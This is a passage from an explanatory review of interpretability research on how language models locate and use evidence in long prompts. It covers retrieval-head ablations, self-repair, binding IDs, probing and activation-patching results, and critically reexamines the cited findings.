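Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1, and 3 to 6% of the heads in each model passed it. Between 45 and 73% scored zero. Further training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between model families.

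### Switching the heads off

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 top-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50% on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. The errors also changed as the researchers masked more heads. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a particular San Francisco park. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads masked, it wrote a fluent sentence recommending the beach instead.

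They also wrote questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% in one reported result and 23.1% in the other. Masking random heads made no significant difference.

On three reasoning benchmarks, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning but had little effect when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the model, while written reasoning keeps referring back to the question. This can't be the whole explanation for the maths problems, because their numbers appear only in the question. The model's direct answers may have been wrong so often that masking could not lower its accuracy much further.

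A stricter control chooses the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, since some layers may be more sensitive to any ablation. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used this control on models that went through a long text and listed matching items one by one. Ablating retrieval heads raised the rate of failures to find the next item by 60 percentage points in a Qwen model and 80 in a Gemma model, compared with 10 and 6.7 for the random heads.

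### What an ablation removes

An attention head both selects tokens and moves their content, and ablating it stops both. Many retrieval heads are also close to the output. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* that 18 of the 50 strongest retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B are in the last three layers. A head this late can copy a word from the prompt and directly raise that word's score as the answer. Ablating it removes both the head's ability to locate the evidence and part of the model's ability to use it, and we can't tell from the resulting errors which loss caused them.

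In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) separately tested selecting and moving in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. The model had to continue prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Three *name mover* heads gave this name 59% of their attention on average and raised its score.

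Wang and colleagues found that the name movers copy the names they read, and that four earlier heads influence which name that is. To test the copying, they applied only a head's fixed matrices to the hidden state of a name, as if the head had read only that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To test the influence of the earlier heads, they patched the signals those heads send to the name movers. The name movers then gave more attention to "John" and less to "Mary".

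Even without ablation, the model sometimes gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. This happened in 0.7% of the ordinary sentences, but in 23.4% when an extra sentence mentioned Mary again. In those prompts, the four earlier heads, which usually attend to the repeated name "John", also attended to the second "Mary". This suggests that the model failed to select the right name, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation with an intervention.

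*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* also redirected the selection in working models. Patching in hidden states from a run that had reached item *k* made the model continue with item *k* + 1 in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma. With each run's own states patched in instead, this happened in 0 and 2 trials.

### The heads in natural failures

An unmodified model that answers wrongly still has all its retrieval heads, and they may be working normally. So although ablating these heads makes a model fail, this doesn't show that they cause its natural failures. The retrieval score is a poor way to check, because it depends on what the model writes. If the model in the shed example had answered "upstairs", a head that gave its largest weight to "shed" throughout would have scored zero.

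Wu and colleagues examined where the heads read when the unmasked model made errors. When the model copied irrelevant text, the retrieval heads were active but read from the wrong place. When it invented an answer, they mostly read the first token of the prompt, which often receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. Both patterns are consistent with failures to locate evidence, but Wu and colleagues give no counts and did not test whether redirecting the heads would improve the answers.

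Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, introduced a score that does not depend on the answer:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} A_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the set of tokens in the question, *d* is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. The score is the average share of the question tokens' attention that goes to the relevant passages, so a head can score highly without copying anything.

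Masking the top 32 heads by this score made Llama-3.1-8B fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 by the copying score did much less damage. Which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the detection method. Only 8 heads were on both lists, and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two other methods and found an overlap of only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model.

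Zhang and colleagues also used the query-focused heads to pick passages from a long text, then prompted the model again with only those passages. Llama-3.1-8B's results on two benchmarks were more than 10% better than with the full text. The heads could evidently rank useful passages highly even in prompts that the model handled less well. But a high rank doesn't guarantee that much of a passage's content reaches the answer.

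*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much attention the correct evidence received and how it ranked against the rest of the prompt. Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links between nodes. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the correct link was still among the 5% that received the most attention from the query-focused heads. If "most steps" means at least 50 in every 100, these must include at least 30 of the 80 failed steps, even if they include all 20 successful ones. But the top 5% of 1,000 links is 50 links, so the heads had narrowed the search without necessarily picking out the right one. The amount of attention on the correct link fell sharply, along with accuracy.

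Ye and colleagues then increased the attention that every head gave to the tokens favoured by the query-focused heads. They added log β to these tokens' raw attention scores, which multiplies their weights by β before normalisation. With β = 3, for example, tokens that held 10% of a head's attention would hold 25%. This raised scores on two difficult benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. These net gains don't give separate repair and damage rates, but they come from an intervention on the model's natural behaviour. They are also consistent with a locating failure, in which too little of the evidence was reaching the answer.

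*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared attention with performance in 126,473 unablated trials on five small models. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. Attention to this statement explained 35 to 58% of the variance in how much probability the correct code lost compared with a short prompt. Prompt length explained only 2 to 8%.

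Most of the loss occurred in prompts that also contained a different code for the river. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without such a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Both statements had the same form, and nothing in the prompt identified the correct one, so with one rival even a perfect reader could only guess. These errors are not failures to locate or use evidence, because the evidence doesn't determine the answer. In trials without a rival, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance, though there was little loss to explain. Liu did not intervene on attention and calls the evidence predictive, not causal.

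*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using passages that are related to the question but wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few of these had the largest advantage over unrelated passages in competing for attention. This, too, was measured without ablation.

### Retrieval-transition heads

Patel and colleagues defined *retrieval-transition heads* for cases where the evidence and the answer are in different languages, so copying exact words isn't enough. If the hidden text contains "shed" and the model writes the German word "Schuppen", a head gets credit when its largest attention weight is on "shed". A second language model matches words across the two languages, and a human check of 50 English-to-Chinese examples found about two thirds of its matches correct. A head counted as either a retrieval head or a retrieval-transition head if its average score for that type reached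 0.01, a much lower threshold than Wu and colleagues' 0.1. By that standard, 203 of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads were retrieval heads in at least one of five languages.

In the same model, only 10 of the top 25 retrieval-transition heads for English were also among its top 25 retrieval heads. The strongest retrieval-transition heads were mostly in the middle layers. Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads at a time and averaged the results over several languages. In every task, the question and answer were in the same language.

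| Model and task | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finding answers in a text | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |

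Masking the retrieval-transition heads reduced performance the most, even though these tasks required no translation. On maths problems in English, masking them cut Llama's accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6%. The heads that Patel and colleagues selected for linking words across languages therefore do something more general.

The random control was less reliable than it appears in the table. Masking 15 random heads in Qwen lowered maths accuracy to 19.2%, while masking 15 retrieval heads lowered it to 21.4%. With so few heads, the result depends heavily on which random ones are drawn.

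The masking formula also does not ablate a head completely. It sets all of the head's raw attention scores to the same large negative number, which is meant to bring the attention weights close to zero. But the softmax function, which converts raw scores into weights, turns equal scores into equal weights that add up to one. The masked head would no longer select particular tokens, but it would still write an average over all of them into the hidden state.

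To see what kind of errors resulted, Patel and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right normally but wrong under both kinds of masking. A larger language model sorted the wrong answers into lost coherence, such as gibberish and endless repetition, and lost retrieval. On the multiple-choice questions, the share of errors with lost coherence was:

| Language | Retrieval heads masked | Retrieval-transition heads masked |
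|---|---|---|
| English | 10.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| German | 13.2% | 64.3% |
| Afrikaans | 26.6% | 82.9% |
| Swahili | 84.2% | 92.6% |

Nearly all the other errors counted as lost retrieval. One of the researchers sorted 50 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 39. They agreed on 37 of the 40 answers that both placed in one of the two main categories, so the judge could mostly tell broken text from fluent text.

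It is less certain that the fluent errors involved lost retrieval. The judge's instructions defined this category as coherent text with missing, incorrect or invented information, which describes most fluent wrong answers. In one example from the instructions, a model correctly calculates that *w* is −9 but then fails to choose the option "−9" from the question. The judge had only the text, which could be the same whether that option never reached the part of the model that forms the answer or reached it and was not used.

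Ablating ordinary retrieval heads can also affect more than retrieval. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives examples in which the ablated model left out names, did not follow formatting instructions and lost track of its own reasoning.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other components compensated. Other heads now raised the right name's score, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and two had read and copied both names equally. Someone who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they had the strongest direct effect on the answer in the intact model.

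Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score.

Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from a scaling step. Before a transformer computes its output scores, it divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the hidden state smaller, and dividing by this smaller number scales up everything that remains. This can restore part of the correct token's score without any other head compensating.

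*The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout. When the experimenters ablated attention in the model's middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the leading token's score. Part of this recovery came from MLPs, which normally lower that score and did so less after the ablation.

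Retrieval heads also have backups, but these are not always enough. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B once for each token of the answer, recorded which heads were copying, masked those heads and ran the model again. An average of about 13 heads copied at each step, and 238 different heads copied at some point. After the masking, several of the model's 20 strongest retrieval heads began to copy at steps where they had been inactive. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

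Backup heads may behave differently in a natural failure, when the usual heads are present but attend to the wrong token. If the backups respond only when the usual heads' output is missing, they won't correct that error. One could test this by leaving a name mover head switched on, forcing its attention onto the wrong name in a sentence the model normally gets right, and checking whether the backup heads still raise the correct name's score.

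## Recalling an assigned value after a long gap

Natural failures are easier to analyse when a prompt contains only two plausible answers. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, used prompts of this form:

*KEY1 = [apple]* … filler … *KEY2 = [banana]* … filler … *What is KEY1? KEY1 = [*

In the two-key task, the model should continue with "apple". All answers come from a set of about 50 short words, each a single token. In the harder first-value task, the prompt assigns three words to the same key, one after another, and asks for the first. The gaps range from 128 to 2,048 tokens of filler.

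Karim and colleagues argue that in most errors the model already holds the right word but outputs a different one, much as Lu and colleagues argued for long key-value lists. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they report probe accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong.

### Gating errors and binding errors

They sort errors by the scores that the model gives at the open bracket. Let $z(x)$ be the score of token *x*, *C* the set of candidate words and *V* the right word. Then

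$$\text{gate margin} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

$$\text{value margin} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

If the gate margin is negative, the model outputs something outside the candidate set, such as a punctuation mark. This is a *gating error*, or Stage 2A. If the gate margin is positive but the value margin is negative, the model outputs the wrong candidate, which is a *binding error*, or Stage 2B.

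Suppose the correct value, "apple", scores 6, "banana" scores 8 and a comma scores 7. The gate margin is 1 and the value margin is −2, so the model makes a binding error and answers "banana". If the comma scored 9, the model would make a gating error and output the comma.

The results, with 800 trials per row, were:

| Model | Task | Gap (tokens) | Accuracy | Gating share of errors | Binding share of errors | Gate margin | Value margin |
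|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | two-key | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 0.56 | −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | first-value | 256 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 0.96 | −3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | two-key | 256 | 27.6% | 40.2% | 59.8% | 0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | first-value | 256 | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 2.10 | −3.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | two-key | 256 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.03 | 2.28 |
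| Gemma-2-2B | first-value | 256 | 80.1% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | two-key | 2,048 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 2.01 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | first-value | 2,048 | 0.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% | −0.08 | −5.14 |

Binding errors are the majority in every row, though Gemma's 100% on the two-key task represents only four errors.

These results depended heavily on the filler. Karim and colleagues chose a filler that induces binding errors by repeating the competing word 12 times at regular intervals. When they repeated a single meaningless token instead, the binding share for Qwen2.5-3B on the two-key task fell from 65.0% to 20.8% at 256 tokens, and from 96.8% to zero at 1,024. But the repeated token also lowered the model's score at 128 tokens, from 99.9% with the competing word in the filler to 3.0%.

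The choice of words seems to matter too. Qwen2.5-3B scored 10.7% on the two-key task in one set of 800 trials and 20.0% in another, with the same gap and type of filler. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and Karim and colleagues mention that the candidate words can differ slightly between sets of trials.

The two labels describe only the output, so a binding error could be either kind of failure. It is a locating failure if only "banana" reached the bracket, and a use failure if both words reached it but "banana" outweighed "apple".

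Karim and colleagues treat gating errors as a problem with format or following instructions, but some of them are better evidence of a use failure than the binding errors are. In a third task, the prompt assigns one word to one key, and the filler contains 12 copies of a decoy word. With a gap of 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 24.0% of trials but scored the right word above every other candidate in 90.7%. So in about 88% of its errors, the right word beat the decoy and lost only to a token outside the candidate set. The output scores show, without a probe, that the evidence had reached them but did not determine the answer. The 88% is approximate because the two accuracy measures are not consistent in every row. For Llama on the two-key task, overall accuracy (38.5%) exceeds accuracy among candidates (36.9%), which should be impossible under the definitions.

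### Decoding the right word from wrong answers

Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the correct word from the hidden state at the bracket, using half of the 800 trials in each condition. They then tested it on the binding errors in the other half. They report probe results only for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Gap (tokens) | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe on binding errors, layer 18 | Probe on binding errors, final layer |
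|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-key | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| two-key | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| first-value | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| first-value | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Every final-layer result is above 2%, the success rate of random guessing among 50 words. The probes had only about eight training examples per word, so more data might have improved them.

However, 2% is a lenient standard, because only two of the 50 words appear in a two-key prompt. A probe that could detect only which candidate words are in the prompt would be right half of the time by guessing between them, or a third of the time in the first-value task. Compared with the guessing rate for its task, 73.9% is clearly better, 35.4% is about the same, and 39.0% and 12.4% are worse.

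A probe might reach even the 73.9% through a shortcut. The competing word appears 13 times in the prompt and the right word once, so the probe could learn to pick the rarer word. The question in the two-key template is also always about KEY1, so a probe might succeed even if nothing in the hidden state links "apple" to KEY1. Asking about KEY2 in the same prompt would test this, but Karim and colleagues report no such control.

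### Available and used information

They also put "present but not used" into the language of information theory. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let *H* be the hidden state at the bracket and *Y* the candidate with the highest score. The *available information*, the *used information* and the *routing efficiency* are

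$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

Since the model computes *Y* from *H*, *Y* cannot contain more information about *V* than *H* does, so η lies between 0 and 1. A low η means that the state contains much more information about the right word than the model's choice does.

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the used information from the error rate ε alone. With *M* equally likely candidates,

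$$I_{\text{used}} \geq \ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. In the first row of the probe table, the right word was the top candidate in 25.5% of trials, so ε is 0.745. For 50 candidates, the bound is 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats, which Karim and colleagues print as 0.45. Putting the probe's accuracy of 0.739 into the same formula gives 3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 = 2.32 nats.

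Because 0.445 is only a minimum, dividing the two figures does not show that the model used about a fifth of what it had. Karim and colleagues write that the bound shows "high error implies low used information", which is not true in general. Suppose a model answered "banana" whenever the right word was "apple", "cherry" whenever it was "banana", and so on through the set. Its accuracy would be zero and the bound would be 0.02 nats, but its answers would identify the right word exactly, so the used information would be the full 3.91 nats.

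In these tasks the lower bound may still be close to the true value. Karim and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when the error rate is the same for every output word and the wrong answers are evenly spread. If each prompt's competing word is drawn at random, outputting it gives almost no information about the right word. The 2.32 nats figure is less reliable than the 0.445 nats figure because it comes only from binding errors rather than from all trials, which is why Karim and colleagues call it a proxy.

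Another formula concerns how much evidence a model needs to overcome a bias towards the wrong answer. Karim and colleagues replace the evidence with a placeholder (*KEY1 = [REDACTED]*) and call the chance that the model still gives the right word its pseudo-prior $\tilde{p}$. To reach accuracy *p*, the model then needs at least

$$p \ln\frac{p}{\tilde{p}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tilde{p}}$$

nats of evidence, which they call "bits-to-trust". Their example uses a pseudo-prior of 0.05 and a target accuracy of 0.9, and they print about 2.25 nats, or 3.2 bits. The formula actually gives 0.9 ln 18 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.601 − 0.225 = 2.38 nats, or 3.4 bits. The slip affects only this illustration.

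Their account of distance has a bigger problem. They cite a theorem about chains in which each step receives information only from the step before it. If every step loses a fixed share, the information falls geometrically with the number of steps. The theorem would suit a network that has to pass "apple" from token to token, but in a transformer, an attention head at the bracket can read the hidden state of "apple" directly, however much filler lies between them. One could make the chain fit a transformer by letting each step include the hidden states of all earlier tokens, but then no step has to lose information.

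### Present where, and for which probe

In one sense, the answer is present on every trial, because the prompt contains it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the hidden states of models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. By the same argument, all the hidden states of a two-key prompt together contain the full 3.91 nats about the right word, whether or not the model answers correctly. The routing efficiency would then just be another measure of the model's performance. A claim that the answer is "present" can help explain an error only if it specifies a position in the network and a class of probes.

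Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to such a class, $\mathcal{V}$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

*X* is the predictor's input and *Y* is its target. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the class can achieve with *X*, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas computation never increases ordinary mutual information.

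*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) uses this measure for probing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a strongly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information even when a linear predictor can use little of it.

The rise in Karim and colleagues' probe accuracy from 8.3% at layer 18 to 73.9% at the final layer has two possible explanations. Attention heads may have moved "apple" to the bracket between those layers, or the word may already have been there in a form that a linear probe could not decode until later layers re-encoded it. Probes at these layers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

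A linear probe is a sensible choice at the final layer because the model's output scores are also a linear function of the state, apart from a rescaling. The 73.9% means that a different linear readout would have done better on those errors. It doesn't measure how many of the model's correct answers that readout would get wrong.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) estimate how much a hidden state adds to what a baseline provides, which would help with the shortcuts described above. For the two-key task, a suitable baseline would be a list of the candidate words in the prompt and how often each occurs. If adding the hidden state improved predictions over the list alone, the state would have to contain some information about which word goes with which key.

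### Restating the value near the question

Karim and colleagues got the largest improvement by changing the prompt to restate the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With a gap of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400 on the two-key task, and from 0 to 76.3% on the first-value task. With a gap of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 0 to 85.3% on the two-key task.

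This is a form of oracle evidence test, and it shows that the models can give the right word when a copy is close by. It does not confirm a use failure, because a nearby copy makes the word easier to locate. If the heads at the bracket had failed to read the original "apple", they could now read the copy. The restatements also put the right word after the competing one, and at 1,024 tokens they add up to eight copies of it, which partly offsets the 12 decoys. There is no probe result for this gap, but the probe had already fallen to 39.0% at 512 tokens, so the right word may not have been decodable in the 399 errors that the restatements repaired.

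Karim and colleagues define two controls in an appendix. In the *sham* control, the inserted statements have the same format but irrelevant content, and they expect this to help little. In the *wrong-value* control, the statements give the competing word, which they expect to steer the model to that word. Their code supports both controls, but the paper reports results for neither. The expected results would rule out the explanation that the repeated format alone helps. They would not separate failures to locate evidence from failures to use it, because a model that simply reads the nearest inserted statement would behave the same way.

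On the first-value task with a gap of 2,048, restating raised Llama's accuracy only from 0 to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to gating, since the model no longer output candidate words. But the average value margin after restating was still −1.35, so the right word also tended to score below another candidate.

In a more natural task about notes, with larger models and answer options in random order, distance does not seem to cause the errors. Gemma-2-9b-it scored 33.0% with no filler and 82.0% with 2,048 tokens of filler, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.5% and 43.0%. Restating the answer improved both models' scores even without filler, when there was no long gap. It raised Gemma's score to between 99.5% and 100% at every filler length, including zero, and Llama's to 51.0% with no filler and 60.0% with 2,048 tokens.

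### Patching the late layers

To find the layers responsible, Karim and colleagues built about 160 pairs of prompts for each of three models, all with a gap of 256 tokens. The two prompts in a pair had the same keys and values in the same places. The clean prompt had random tokens as filler, while the corrupt one had the filler with 12 copies of the competing word and led to a binding error. They copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time from the clean run into the corrupt run. With *m* as the right word's score minus the competing word's score, they measured

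$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean full recovery, and a negative value means that the patch made things worse. These were the two highest attention results and the two lowest MLP results among the last eight layers of each model:

| Model and task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, two-key | 0.18 (layer 33), 0.11 (layer 32) | −0.20 (layer 35), −0.11 (layer 34) |
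| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, first-value | 0.23 (layer 21), 0.21 (layer 26) | −0.10 (layer 25), −0.04 (layer 21) |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, first-value | 0.36 (layer 25), 0.31 (layer 22) | −0.19 (layer 25), −0.16 (layer 23) |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the correct binding and late MLPs corrupt it. The claim about MLPs is doubtful for Llama even under their own interpretation, because five of its eight MLPs, including the last, had positive values.

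The attention results suggest that these are failures to locate the evidence. Content from other tokens can reach the bracket only through attention, so if attention output from the clean run helps, the failing run's attention must have brought too little of the right word or too much of the wrong one. Karim and colleagues also found an attention head in Gemma that seems to bring too much of the wrong word. Switching it off in the failing runs raised the right word's margin by 0.508.

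The MLP results are hard to reconcile with the claim that late MLPs corrupt the answer. Patching the clean run's MLP output into the failing run lowered the right word's margin, so the failing run's own MLP output was better for the right word. If the failing run's MLPs were pushing the model towards the wrong word, the patch should have raised that margin.

*The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs often lowered the score of the leading token, which suggests an explanation. In a clean run, "apple" leads, so the MLPs would lower its score. In a failing run, "banana" leads, so they would lower that instead. Copying the clean MLP output into the failing run would then lower "apple" instead of "banana", even if no MLP caused the original error. Karim and colleagues did not test this.

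Patching results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the main choices one by one. In tests of GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they corrupted the prompt by either adding random noise to the landmark's name or replacing it with another landmark. The peak effect of patching the middle MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise may put a model into states that never occur in normal use. In GPT-2 small, noise made the name mover heads split their attention between the two names in the prompt, 26% to 21%, but after a replacement they kept their usual pattern with the names' roles exchanged.

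The result also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda changed. Patching found at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the two earlier names.

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the outcome as the difference between two scores, because probabilities can hide harmful components. In one test, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03.

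Karim and colleagues did use a score difference, but their clean and corrupt prompts have gaps of the same length and differ only in the filler. The patches can therefore show which components react to the repeated competing word. Studying the effect of distance would require a clean run with a shorter gap.

Another problem with score differences, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn about, is that a patch can improve them just by lowering the wrong answer's score. Looking at the two scores separately would reveal this, but Karim and colleagues report only the difference. For Gemma's layer 23 MLP, one of the two that look most harmful, the sign of the effect also depends on the formula. The average restoration is −0.16, but the average change in the margin itself is +0.07. Restoration is a ratio, so pairs whose clean and corrupt margins are close together can dominate its average.

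### How models tie a value to its key

To answer correctly, a model has to keep track of the fact that "apple" belongs to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with prompts that tie each person to a country: Alice lives in the capital of France, for example, and Bob in that of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where one of them lives. They found that the model LLaMA-30B marks the two members of a pair with matching labels, which they call *binding IDs*. Each label is a vector added to the hidden state. For the person *e* and the country *a* in pair *k*,

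$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where *f* represents the person or country itself and *b* is the label. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

They tested this by swapping the countries' labels while leaving the rest of the hidden states alone. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for Alice and from 1.00 to 0.03 for Bob, because the model gave each the other's city. When they also swapped the people's labels, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

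Feng and Steinhardt also moved the hidden states to different positions in the prompt. The pairs stayed intact, but countries in later positions received somewhat higher scores, regardless of which person they belonged to. A bias like this would favour "banana" over "apple" in the two-key task even if the model had labelled both correctly.

These prompts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They identified three ways in which a model finds the answer to "What does Ann love?" in a list that includes "Ann loves pie":

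- The *positional* mechanism looks up the group by its place in the list.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the group that contains "Ann".
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to "pie" itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the mechanisms by copying the last token's hidden state from a second prompt, designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. The positional mechanism determined the answers at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups.

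A simple formula reproduces this behaviour. The score of the answer in group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve that is widest in the middle of the list, while the other two terms each favour exactly one group. The weights of those two terms also vary with the group. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2b-it scored 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a version with only an exact position.

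To test for the reflexive pointer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the hidden state from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that did not mention cod. Copying the state at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the state pointed to "cod" without yet containing it as an answer. A probe might well decode "cod" from such a pointer. If the model then failed to follow the pointer, the result would look like a failure to use evidence, judging by the probe, even though the model had never retrieved the word.

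Filler weakens these mechanisms unevenly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded a list with up to 10,000 tokens of neutral sentences, Gemma-2-2b-it relied less on the lexical mechanism, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may explain why models miss evidence in the middle of long prompts.

It may also help explain why every model in Karim and colleagues' table did worse on the first-value task. All three assignments in that task use the same key, so the model cannot identify the right word by the key alone and has to rely on the order in which the words appeared.

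## Correcting a wrong answer from the model's own hidden state

Karim and colleagues always asked about the same key, so their probe could have found the right word without identifying which key it belonged to. Ravulapalli and colleagues removed this possibility by asking about every entry in a list. They then used the probe's answer to correct the model.

Their prompts resemble the task list with Anna and Boris. Each pairs eight nouns from a set of 47 at random with eight actions from a set of 25. Each of the 16 models answered 600 prompts in each of three runs, and the reported results come from a third of these. The baseline is 1 in 8 (12.5%), the accuracy of guessing among the eight actions in the prompt, which is stricter than the 4% expected from guessing among all 25.

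Fourteen models made enough errors to measure. On these errors, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.196 above the 0.125 baseline (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). Accuracy ranged from 0.08 for Pythia-410M to 0.65 for OPT-1.3B, with a median of 0.29.

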